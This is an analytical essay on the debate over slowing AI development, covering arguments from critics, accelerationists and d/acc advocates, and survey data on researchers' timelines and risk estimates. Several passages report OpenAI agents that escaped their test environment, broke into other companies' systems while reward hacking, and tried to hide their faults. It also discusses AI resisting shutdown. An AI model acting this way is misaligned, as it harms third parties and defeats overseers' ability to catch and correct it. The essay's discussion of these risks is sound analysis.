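Opponents of restrictions on AI argue that they would do harm and still fail to contain dangerous capabilities. Nuclear controls work, as far as they do, because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce would eventually require governments to license models and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supporters of a treaty would reply that advanced chips are the equivalent of uranium, which is why MIRI's draft includes such extensive provisions for tracking them. Chip controls could slow the development of new models, but they would do little about models people had already downloaded.

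Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a rule needs stronger justification the more "extraordinary" it is. A rule is more extraordinary if it acts before harm occurs, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. On this view, a ban on releasing a useful model because criminals might misuse it burdens the wrong party. No criminal user was involved in the July break-in. OpenAI's own agents carried it out on OpenAI's computers, so a rule about how OpenAI tests its models would fall on the party responsible. Amodei also wants Congress to pass his proposals through ordinary legislation. They are precautionary, but less extraordinary than the measures Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind.

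Kapoor and Narayanan's position also leaves some room for delay. They say that good voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the American federal government is bad at all this. Someone who wants a slowdown could accept their whole programme and argue that it will take years, while much stronger models arrive every few months. They reply that restrictions would gain only a few months, so the urgent task is to build the defences. This is a good reason not to rely on a slowdown alone, but even a few months could matter to a hospital that is repairing its systems.

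### Yann LeCun and the road to human-level AI

LeCun doubts that current methods will lead to the systems people fear. In July 2025, while still at Meta, he called large language models a "dead end" for anyone interested in human-level AI, according to Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025). He said they fall short in reasoning, planning and lasting memory. His alternative, JEPA, builds an internal model of the world from images and video, and compares abstract descriptions of them instead of individual pixels.

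If he is right, companies can train larger language models at full speed without reaching superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would prohibit something they couldn't build anyway. But a system can be dangerous long before it matches people at everything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, didn't need a human-level understanding of the physical world.

The claim about planning also looks weaker than it did in 2025. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues examined Google's claim in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system. They criticised Google for withholding the code and for calling instructions thousands of lines long a "single prompt". But they still counted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with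 little or no help. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the usual idea of superintelligence, so their assessment is hard to dismiss as company publicity.

LeCun's doubts also apply only to language models. If JEPA or another approach succeeded, it might produce human-level AI sooner than researchers who rely on language models expect. Doubt about language models is a reason to expect more time, but it doesn't show that human-level AI would be safe once somebody found the right method.

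### Whether a slowdown concentrates power

LeCun thinks the public has been warned about the wrong danger. He expects that people will soon get most of what they read, watch and look up through AI systems, and that a few companies could control what those systems show them. He wants many open models, so that people can choose among different biases as they choose among newspapers.

A slowdown could reduce competition in AI. Large companies can afford to follow safety rules more easily than small ones. Developers of open models also have more trouble meeting strict rules, because they can't monitor or withdraw their models after release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that an uncontrolled release is "entirely out of your hands". If such rules eliminated open models, the companies that had asked for the rules would face less competition.

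In a post on November 22, 2026, LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would keep control (reproduced in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, 2026). He compared this to an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic script, although NDTV notes that historians dispute parts of that story. In July, Amodei had said that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. That qualification matters because whoever decides which capabilities are dangerous also decides which open models are legal.

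Others share LeCun's suspicion of the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry called the September appeals self-serving and said that slowing development benefits companies already in the lead, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI not to seek special treatment from regulators.

Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on its design. Amodei's proposed waiting period would mainly hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while smaller competitors caught up. Expensive tests for every developer would mainly hold back the smaller companies. Amodei also wants controls on chips, which would protect American companies from Chinese ones, so Chinese suspicion of his plan is understandable.

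The current course could concentrate power too, and the September paper by Pachocki, Hinton and others gives this as a reason for limits. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shares LeCun's worry about control by a handful of companies and wants broad access to open models, but he also supports "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right. These views are compatible, because the risk of concentration is a good reason to prefer some kinds of slowdown over others and to be wary of rules that the leading companies write for themselves.

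### Leaving safety to companies and customers

On September 15, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. He thinks each company can already move as slowly as safety requires, and has good reasons to. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes his claim that "trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that set models apart. People won't use an agent that ignores their instructions, and a company whose system causes harm can face expensive lawsuits.

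Zuckerberg gave the example of Muse, a model that Meta held back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to wait. He also favours outside evaluators, and said Meta had committed to using most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a related argument at a conference that month. He called safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argued that people can control AI systems because they build them, so he sees less need for new regulation or a slowdown. In his view, companies should not release products unless they are confident the products are safe, and the market will hold them to account. Both men have a commercial interest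 in this conclusion, since Meta was trying to catch up with the leading AI companies and Nvidia sells them chips.

Market pressure has some effect, as in the Muse delay. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI, after its security incidents, temporarily slowed its scaling and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). No law required this, but OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked other companies, and Altman later said that slowing down had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that expects to face that disadvantage alone has a reason to do less than safety requires.

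The victims of the July attack were not OpenAI's customers choosing between products, so their dissatisfaction did not directly threaten its sales. They could sue, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that Amodei or MIRI describe. Customers also can't punish faults they don't see, and OpenAI's agents tried to hide theirs. A system that follows its user's wishes may still be unsafe for everyone else, because the user may be a criminal.

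Competition can make self-regulation fail, as it has in other industries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which concealed the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Boeing did this even though it had customers, a reputation and legal liability, all the incentives Zuckerberg relies on.

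Huang is right that people built these systems, but that doesn't mean they can control them. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, warned in July that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Some people blame the 2026 break-ins on careless engineering rather than on AI that nobody can control. The writer Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the safety problem is real either way. But the cause still matters for the remedy, because careful engineers could fix carelessness without slowing research if their employers gave them time.

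By October, Meta was close enough to the leaders for its choices to affect everyone else. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, calls Zuckerberg an accelerationist and argues that coordination fails if one party refuses. Zuckerberg's September post didn't ask for faster progress, but leaving the pace to each company lets any of them speed up.

### The Hong Kong forum

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, senior Chinese experts also rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount," according to Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post. He wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy rather than hold back progress over any single worry.

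Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This exception could be broad enough to include OpenAI's agents, which left the environment that was supposed to contain them. On a narrow reading, it covers hardly anything yet, since people still supervise even Anthropic's most automated research.

The exception is also hard to enforce without testing systems before they are used. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, regulators applying Gao's exception would have to examine models during development and pause some until they knew whether those models would cross the limits, which would be similar to parts of Amodei's plan.

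Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. Like Huang, he described AI as an engineering system that people build. He compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

Aviation is an awkward model for letting the market set the pace of AI. Manufacturers can't sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after a crash. AI companies face nothing as strict in the United States, so a government that copied aviation would probably slow the release of new models, even if it set no limit on research. Certification can also miss a fault that the manufacturer hides, as it did with the 737 Max, so inspectors would need good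 access to AI companies.

### Harm from systems already in use

Some critics think speed is the wrong subject. They seldom defend the current course, but they don't want a slowdown to be the main response to it. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without understanding them. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the four replied that the people and companies deploying AI were already causing harm. They wanted laws to enforce transparency and accountability and to prevent the exploitation of workers, and they considered talk of powerful digital minds a distraction.

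Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection. A law professor points out in a Jotwell review that their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation, job losses and environmental damage. Someone could agree with them that superintelligence doesn't justify emergency powers and still want much stricter rules for existing AI.

Later versions of the objection focus on who gains from frightening predictions. TVW reports that some sceptics expect such predictions to lead to regulation that suits large technology companies. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, advised scepticism about "tech oligarchs" who may be promoting the idea of extinction for marketing or to keep out competitors. But he also said he would love to see a global agreement to slow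 AI development, though he doubted that governments would reach one. He proposed a national institute to deal with existing and possible future harms.

A slowdown at the frontier would do little about many present harms. If every leading company stopped training today, people could still make deepfakes with existing models, and employers could still use unfair hiring software. People who care mainly about these problems are right to ask for separate laws. However, laws about how customers use AI would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests in July. Holding companies accountable could help with both problems. Gong's compulsory incident reports are a modest example that people on either side of the debate about pace could support.

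## The case for going faster

People who want faster AI progress agree with most supporters of a slowdown that AI will change the world enormously. But they think the greater danger is that cures, cheap energy and higher incomes will arrive late or never.

Their best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. Andreessen endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The manifesto is mostly a list of beliefs, some of which other writers have defended more carefully.

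### Lives that faster progress could save

Andreessen thinks medicine is primitive compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He therefore says that slowing AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". The accusation is excessive, but if AI would save many lives, people would die because of a delay, whether or not anyone is guilty of killing them.

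In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, weighs the risk of human extinction against the lives AI could save. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI could have saved might die in the meantime. He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it.

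Fortune (2023) objected in its response to Andreessen's manifesto that AI could also end lives. A permanent loss of control would forfeit the benefits that a delay only postpones. Barnett's trade-off allows for this possibility, but the manifesto does not.

Fortune also asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine. In a comment on Barnett's post, Guy Raveh suggested speeding up tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing language models. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents that can do many jobs would improve health far more. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction.

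Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, argued that drug development is slow mainly for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Researchers basically knew by about 2000 that an immune signal was involved in Crohn's disease, but Skyrizi, a drug that targets that signal, reached the market only a few years ago. Guthmann estimates that even if AI could invent drugs instantly from 2030, patients would see little difference until the early 2040s.

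Delaying a drug's invention can harm patients even when trials and approval take a long time. If those steps take ten years whenever they begin, inventing the drug one year later means patients get it one year later. Guthmann's objection is stronger if there are too few trials to test the ideas researchers already have. Faster AI would then mostly lengthen the queue, and paying for more trials might save lives sooner. Barnett's argument depends on AI speeding up the trials and factories too. General-purpose agents might do much of that work, but they can't complete a five-year study of side effects in one year.

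### Growth and stagnation

Andreessen argues that economies grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He says growth makes goods cheaper and pays for research, welfare programmes and national defence. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates and the rest goes to everyone else.

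On this reasoning, a richer society can also afford to make technology safer. Andreessen similarly says that advanced societies improve the environment while stagnant ones ruin it. But growth pays for AI safety only if somebody spends the money on it, and AI companies can spend their extra revenue on larger models instead.

Accelerationists also disagree about how ordinary people would share in the growth. Andreessen says free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology, and he rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals". Barnett and his co-founders expect machines to take over virtually all jobs. If they are right, most people could no longer get their share through wages. They would need to own part of the economy or receive payments from those who did, most obviously the universal basic income that Andreessen rejects.

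Andreessen's other economic worry is stagnation. He thinks societies that stop growing start fighting over what they have and eventually collapse. Slow progress would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better technology could remove, such as pandemics. If these dangers carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and advanced AI would end them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point to the total risk.

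This is a real harm of waiting, but the calculation leaves out any danger that AI itself adds. A system that can design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Andreessen's example of nuclear power is more persuasive. He blames excessive caution for preventing its expansion, and countries that did not build reactors often burned coal and gas instead. Caution about one danger can therefore prolong another, but whether this is true of AI depends on how dangerous AI is.

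### National power and the US administration

Andreessen also argues that liberal democracies get their economic and military strength from technology, and that technologically weak democracies lose to autocracies. The country that leads in a technology has more say over how others use it and the terms on which they can buy it.

This is a reason to stay ahead, but not always a reason to go faster. A country can keep its lead by slowing its rivals, as Amodei wants to do with chip controls, or it can agree with them that everyone will slow down. The argument also assumes that the leading country can control what it builds. Katja Grace argued in 2022 that if it can't, it gains nothing by building it first.

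The Trump administration has made the national argument the basis of its policy. A January 2025 executive order set the goal of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, proposed removing regulations and issuing data centre permits faster. In September 2026, the administration still opposed a slowdown.

Some supporters of faster progress also object to regulation that stops short of limiting speed. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* describes a dispute in August between Amodei and Sacks, the presidential adviser. A DMV is an American office that issues driving licences, and many Americans associate it with long queues. Kahn responds that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

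The administration's position is a policy stance and should not count as another expert opinion in favour of speed. A government can want to beat China without having a view on whether Barnett is right about extinction. The Action Plan called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which would make little sense if the administration thought control was already assured.

### Effective accelerationism

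Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement to advance technology as fast as possible. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Andreessen puts him and another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, at the top of his list of "patron saints". Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

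Jezos and bayeslord start from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. Living things do this well, and intelligent ones do it better. They regard capitalism as a still larger form of intelligence that directs resources to where they are useful. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

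Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. The universe also tends towards the death of every living thing, but that doesn't mean doctors should hasten it. Someone who values growing civilisations has a reason to promote them, but that reason comes from their values rather than from physics.

Their second argument is more useful. It relies on Fisher's theorem in evolutionary biology, which they summarise as follows, where *w* is the fitness of an individual and *w̄* is the average fitness of the population:

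$$\frac{d\bar{w}}{dt}\propto \operatorname{Var}(w)$$

A population improves faster when its members differ more, because selection has more variation to act on. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to companies and institutions. They argue that regulators work with simple models of a complicated world and write rules that make everyone behave alike, while people in a free market try many things at once and keep what works.

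This is a good argument for experiments, but selection works only if other experiments survive when one fails. Other companies can carry on after one goes bankrupt, but not after a catastrophe that kills everyone. The argument is also more about central control than about speed, so someone could accept it and worry mainly that a few AI companies will dominate. In the post that Willison reproduced, for example, Jeremy Howard wants to open up AI self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible".

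Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc supporters have no particular loyalty to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread through space. People who share this view may see little loss in machines replacing humanity, but most people who want AI to cure diseases presumably want humans to survive and benefit from the cures.

### Mechanize and the inevitability of automation

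Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the company's founders, argues that people have little choice about which technologies they develop. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

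The founders reject the usual counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that societies could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were nearly as good, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so the lack of cloned people shows little about whether societies could resist a technology that paid off very quickly, as AI that can do any job would. The founders conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for someone else to start it.

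Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that this denies human agency, since people could get better at coordinating even though they do it badly today. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation is inevitable, it does not follow that sooner is better. They concede that delaying a technology may be possible, and the dispute about pace is over whether to delay AI. Their case for speed relies on a separate claim that automation will bring longer lives and great abundance, so it depends on the benefits and risks of AI.

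They also have a financial interest in the answer. Their essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) shows how much such work could be worth. This interest is a reason to check their arguments carefully, just as it is with Anthropic's arguments.

### Making AI safe by using it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Mechanize's founders dispute the comparison between AI training and evolution (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every number in the system directly, so they think it resembles a person's upbringing more than it resembles evolution. Upbringing shapes values, so a child raised where everyone condemns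 lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

This weakens MIRI's analogy, because training gives developers finer control than evolution had. But a child also learns from what adults reward in practice. If Christiano is right that current methods often reward cheating, finer control could make a system better at cheating.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the claim that developers get only one attempt. They expect AI systems to pass through a long period in which they are powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft today, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer anyone. Developers could find and correct faults during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In his January post, Barnett adds that cars, planes and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people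 used them widely, and that a halt would interrupt this learning.

If safety comes from experience, however, very fast progress leaves less time to gain it before the next model is released. The commenter titotal asked Barnett how fast AI should progress and what should change to reach that speed. Barnett answered other comments but not this one. His argument supports continuing to develop and release AI, but it doesn't show that AI is now progressing too slowly.

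In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he can understand why the founders started Mechanize if they believe that AGI is relatively far off, that the problems will be easy, and that going faster won't make them harder. He thinks these beliefs are wrong.

Barnett also rejects the argument that so many people could live in the future that any reduction in extinction risk outweighs faster medical progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that more than 10²³ people could live if humanity settled space. Barnett replies that AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the loss would be the eight billion people now alive. He considers that loss an absolute disaster, but one to weigh against the billions of people AI might help.

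David Denkenberger, another commenter, replied that this argument works only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as valuable as one run by people. Barnett said that preventing a takeover might only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger argued that unless that loss is certain, even a small chance of avoiding it permanently leaves an enormous amount at stake. Barnett also relies on the claim that distant effects are too uncertain to guide policy. Guthmann complained that Barnett treats the harms of AI as unpredictable while assuming the benefits.

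### The summer of 2026

All these essays predate the news of the break-in at Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether it changed their authors' minds. Andreessen's manifesto also predates the news, although his firm reposted a 2023 discussion of it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on January 1, 2026. Altman is the clearest example of a leading accelerationist who changed position.

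The break-in partly fits what Mechanize's founders expected. In November 2025 they named reward hacking, in which a system finds an illegitimate way to score well, among the most plausible future risks. The break-in was an attempt at reward hacking, and nobody has shown that the agents wanted to kill anyone. The founders could say that it belongs to the middle period they described, when systems have faults that people can study and correct.

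But their confidence depends on developers noticing faults in time, and OpenAI took two months to notice this one. If OpenAI had built several models in that time, each based on the last, it could have passed the fault on to later models before finding it. Anyone who still favours acceleration needs a reason to think fault detection will improve at least as fast as capabilities.

### Speeding up defence

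Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI was different from earlier inventions and that the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic.

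Buterin would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools for checking claims online. He prefers these to strict central control partly because they protect people without requiring them to trust whoever is in charge. Someone could therefore want faster progress on vaccines and slower progress on the most advanced AI.

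In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin, an advocate of acceleration, suggested a way to slow AI down if legal liability for its harms proved too weak. Industrial AI chips would be built to stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. In an emergency, this would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. AI that finds software flaws helps hospitals fix them and criminals exploit them. Barnett told Raveh more generally that what makes AI agents useful also makes them risky. He is probably right about general-purpose agents, and Pachocki's argument that defenders will need very strong models supports this. The point applies much less clearly to air filters or vaccine factories, which have little use in an attack. Governments could speed up work on these now without first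 settling how fast frontier AI should progress.

### What researchers who want faster progress believe

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that 38% of those who answered the question on pace preferred faster progress, but it did not ask them why. They may have wanted benefits for patients, economic growth or progress in their own research. National competition is a less likely reason, because the question assumed that every project would speed up equally. It is also unknown how many of them share Barnett's low estimate of the risk. Asking them which technologies they wanted to speed up, and what they expected to gain, would show whether their views are closer to Andreessen's or Buterin's.

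## How views on pace relate to timelines, risk estimates and employment

One might expect people who think powerful AI is coming soon, or that it is dangerous, to want slower progress, and people who earn their living from AI to want faster progress. Researchers have measured only some of these relationships. Field looked most closely at how such beliefs fit together, in a survey that asked respondents to rate nine statements about AI and give their preferred timing for AGI.

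### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and that anyone can switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those in the tool cluster tended to want AGI soon or as fast as possible, while those in the agent cluster wanted to wait.

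Respondents who wanted AGI soon slightly agreed, on average, that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while those who would never build AGI disagreed. The average ratings were 3.4 and 1.8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If an off switch always works, most mistakes with AI can be undone and moving fast carries little risk.

These links can be weak. Field counts two beliefs as connected if their correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, is at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.25, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Field describes the link between preferred timing and the perceived seriousness of the risk as among the strongest in the data. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different aims would seek the same means, such as survival) were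 somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23.

A few safety researchers may also account for part of the pattern. At most ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, and apparently only seven of them rated the statements, since their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh. They rated the off-switch statement 1.29 on average, compared with 2.93 among academics. By themselves, these seven would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between trusting the off switch and thinking the risks overstated, even if the two beliefs were unrelated among everyone else.

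Field suggests that some people are sceptical about AI risk because they don't know the research. Of respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Grace and colleagues raise the same problem with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or something comparable, and those who had thought little gave 5%. A preference for fast progress could also make people more likely to believe that AI can always be turned off.

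In one experiment that bears on causation, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, ranging from Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem to a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. This suggests that a little more information would not bring the two sides together, though a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of experience.

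### Inevitable does not mean soon

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses the University College London survey of summer 2024. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

The survey doesn't show that people with short timelines favor faster progress. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out that the question about inevitability mentioned no date. Someone could be sure that AGI will arrive but not expect it until 2150. MIRI's researchers, on the other hand, worry that superintelligence could come soon but think a treaty could prevent it. Field's results could be misread in a similar way, because the "timelines" in that survey are the dates people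 want, not the dates they expect.

Belief that AGI is inevitable may affect views on pace because it makes a ban look pointless. But Tech Brew reports that people who held this belief were also more likely to see more benefits than risks, which could explain their preference for speed equally well.

About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The first group was also keener on speed, but its members who favored speed may not be the ones with this worry, since 95% of the group named something else.

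### What the largest survey leaves unmeasured

AI Impacts has asked researchers about pace, timelines and extinction, and its sample is the largest that could show directly how the three are related. Grace and colleagues compare forecasts and risk estimates by region, workplace and how much thought people had given the subject, but they don't report how answers on pace varied with timelines or extinction estimates. Neither does Portfolio in its account of the second survey.

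In 2023, 35% of those asked wanted slower progress, and 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Based on the published totals alone, these could be mostly the same people or entirely different ones.

The change between the two surveys is weak evidence that higher risk estimates and shorter timelines don't reliably make researchers want to slow down. By December 2024 the median estimate for extinction or something comparable had doubled from 5% to 10%, and the combined forecast for HLMI had moved five years earlier, but the share who wanted slower progress stayed at about a third. However, the mean risk estimate rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubled median overstates the shift. The share who wanted "much slower" progress did increase, so perhaps the rising concern mostly affected people who were already cautious.

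AI Impacts could settle much of this with data it already has. All but 74 of the 2,778 respondents to its 2023 survey gave a probability for extremely bad outcomes, so at least 601 of the 675 who answered the question on pace answered both questions.

### Timelines and risk estimates together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides a recent reference point for judging whether a timeline is short or long. In April and May 2026 the institute asked AI experts, and forecasters with strong records, when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

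The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The forecasters' median was 2047. After allowing for the chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050. By this standard, a timeline is short if the expected date is before 2039 and long if it is 2050 or later.

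The panel may be underestimating the speed of progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. A model reached 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open. Timelines are also much shorter when the definition of AGI is easier to meet. The Cybernews survey of October 2026 defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech, 22% of respondents said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years.

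Some experts combine short timelines with high risk estimates. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who once thought advanced AI was decades or centuries away, now says it might take just a few years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Yann LeCun, by contrast, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%, according to Field.

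| | High risk estimate | Low risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Hinton and Bengio: prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees. Christiano: slow down now. | Some Cybernews respondents, from Playtech: at least 15 of 103 expected AGI within five years and a good long-run effect. Their views on pace are not reported separately. |
| **Long timeline, or no fixed date** | Yudkowsky and Soares: ban superintelligence, whenever it might become possible. | LeCun: no restrictions that would eliminate open models. Barnett: go faster. |

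Two of the table's cells are hard to fill with well-known people. Executives such as Jensen Huang say that people can control AI, but that is not a forecast. The figure of 15 in the table is a minimum. Of the 103 respondents, 68 expected AGI within five years and 50 expected a good effect, so at least 15 must have expected both. Expecting a good effect is also not quite the same as thinking extinction unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares are in the lower row because their argument doesn't depend on a date, not because they expect a long wait.

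Even so, the table shows that a person's timeline alone doesn't determine the pace they prefer. Hinton, Bengio and Christiano all take seriously the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon, but the measures they propose range from a slowdown to a prohibition. LeCun and Matthew Barnett both consider the risk very low. LeCun thinks current methods won't lead to human-level AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz understood Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize to think AGI is relatively far off. Yet of the two, only Barnett argues for acceleration, because he gives great weight to the lives that faster medical progress could save.

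A short timeline can support opposite conclusions. It can lead one person to want a slowdown because little time is left to prepare, and another to want to hurry for fear that a rival will get there first. A long timeline can make a slowdown seem unnecessary or haste seem safe.

A single date also doesn't show how uncertain people are. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast from 2023 that gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who accepted that forecast would have a fairly long timeline but could still want a slowdown because of the 10% chance. Similarly, Hinton's estimate shows only that he thinks such dangerous AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, not that he expects it by then.

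### Caution without fear of extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues report that only about 3% of researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their chief worry. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

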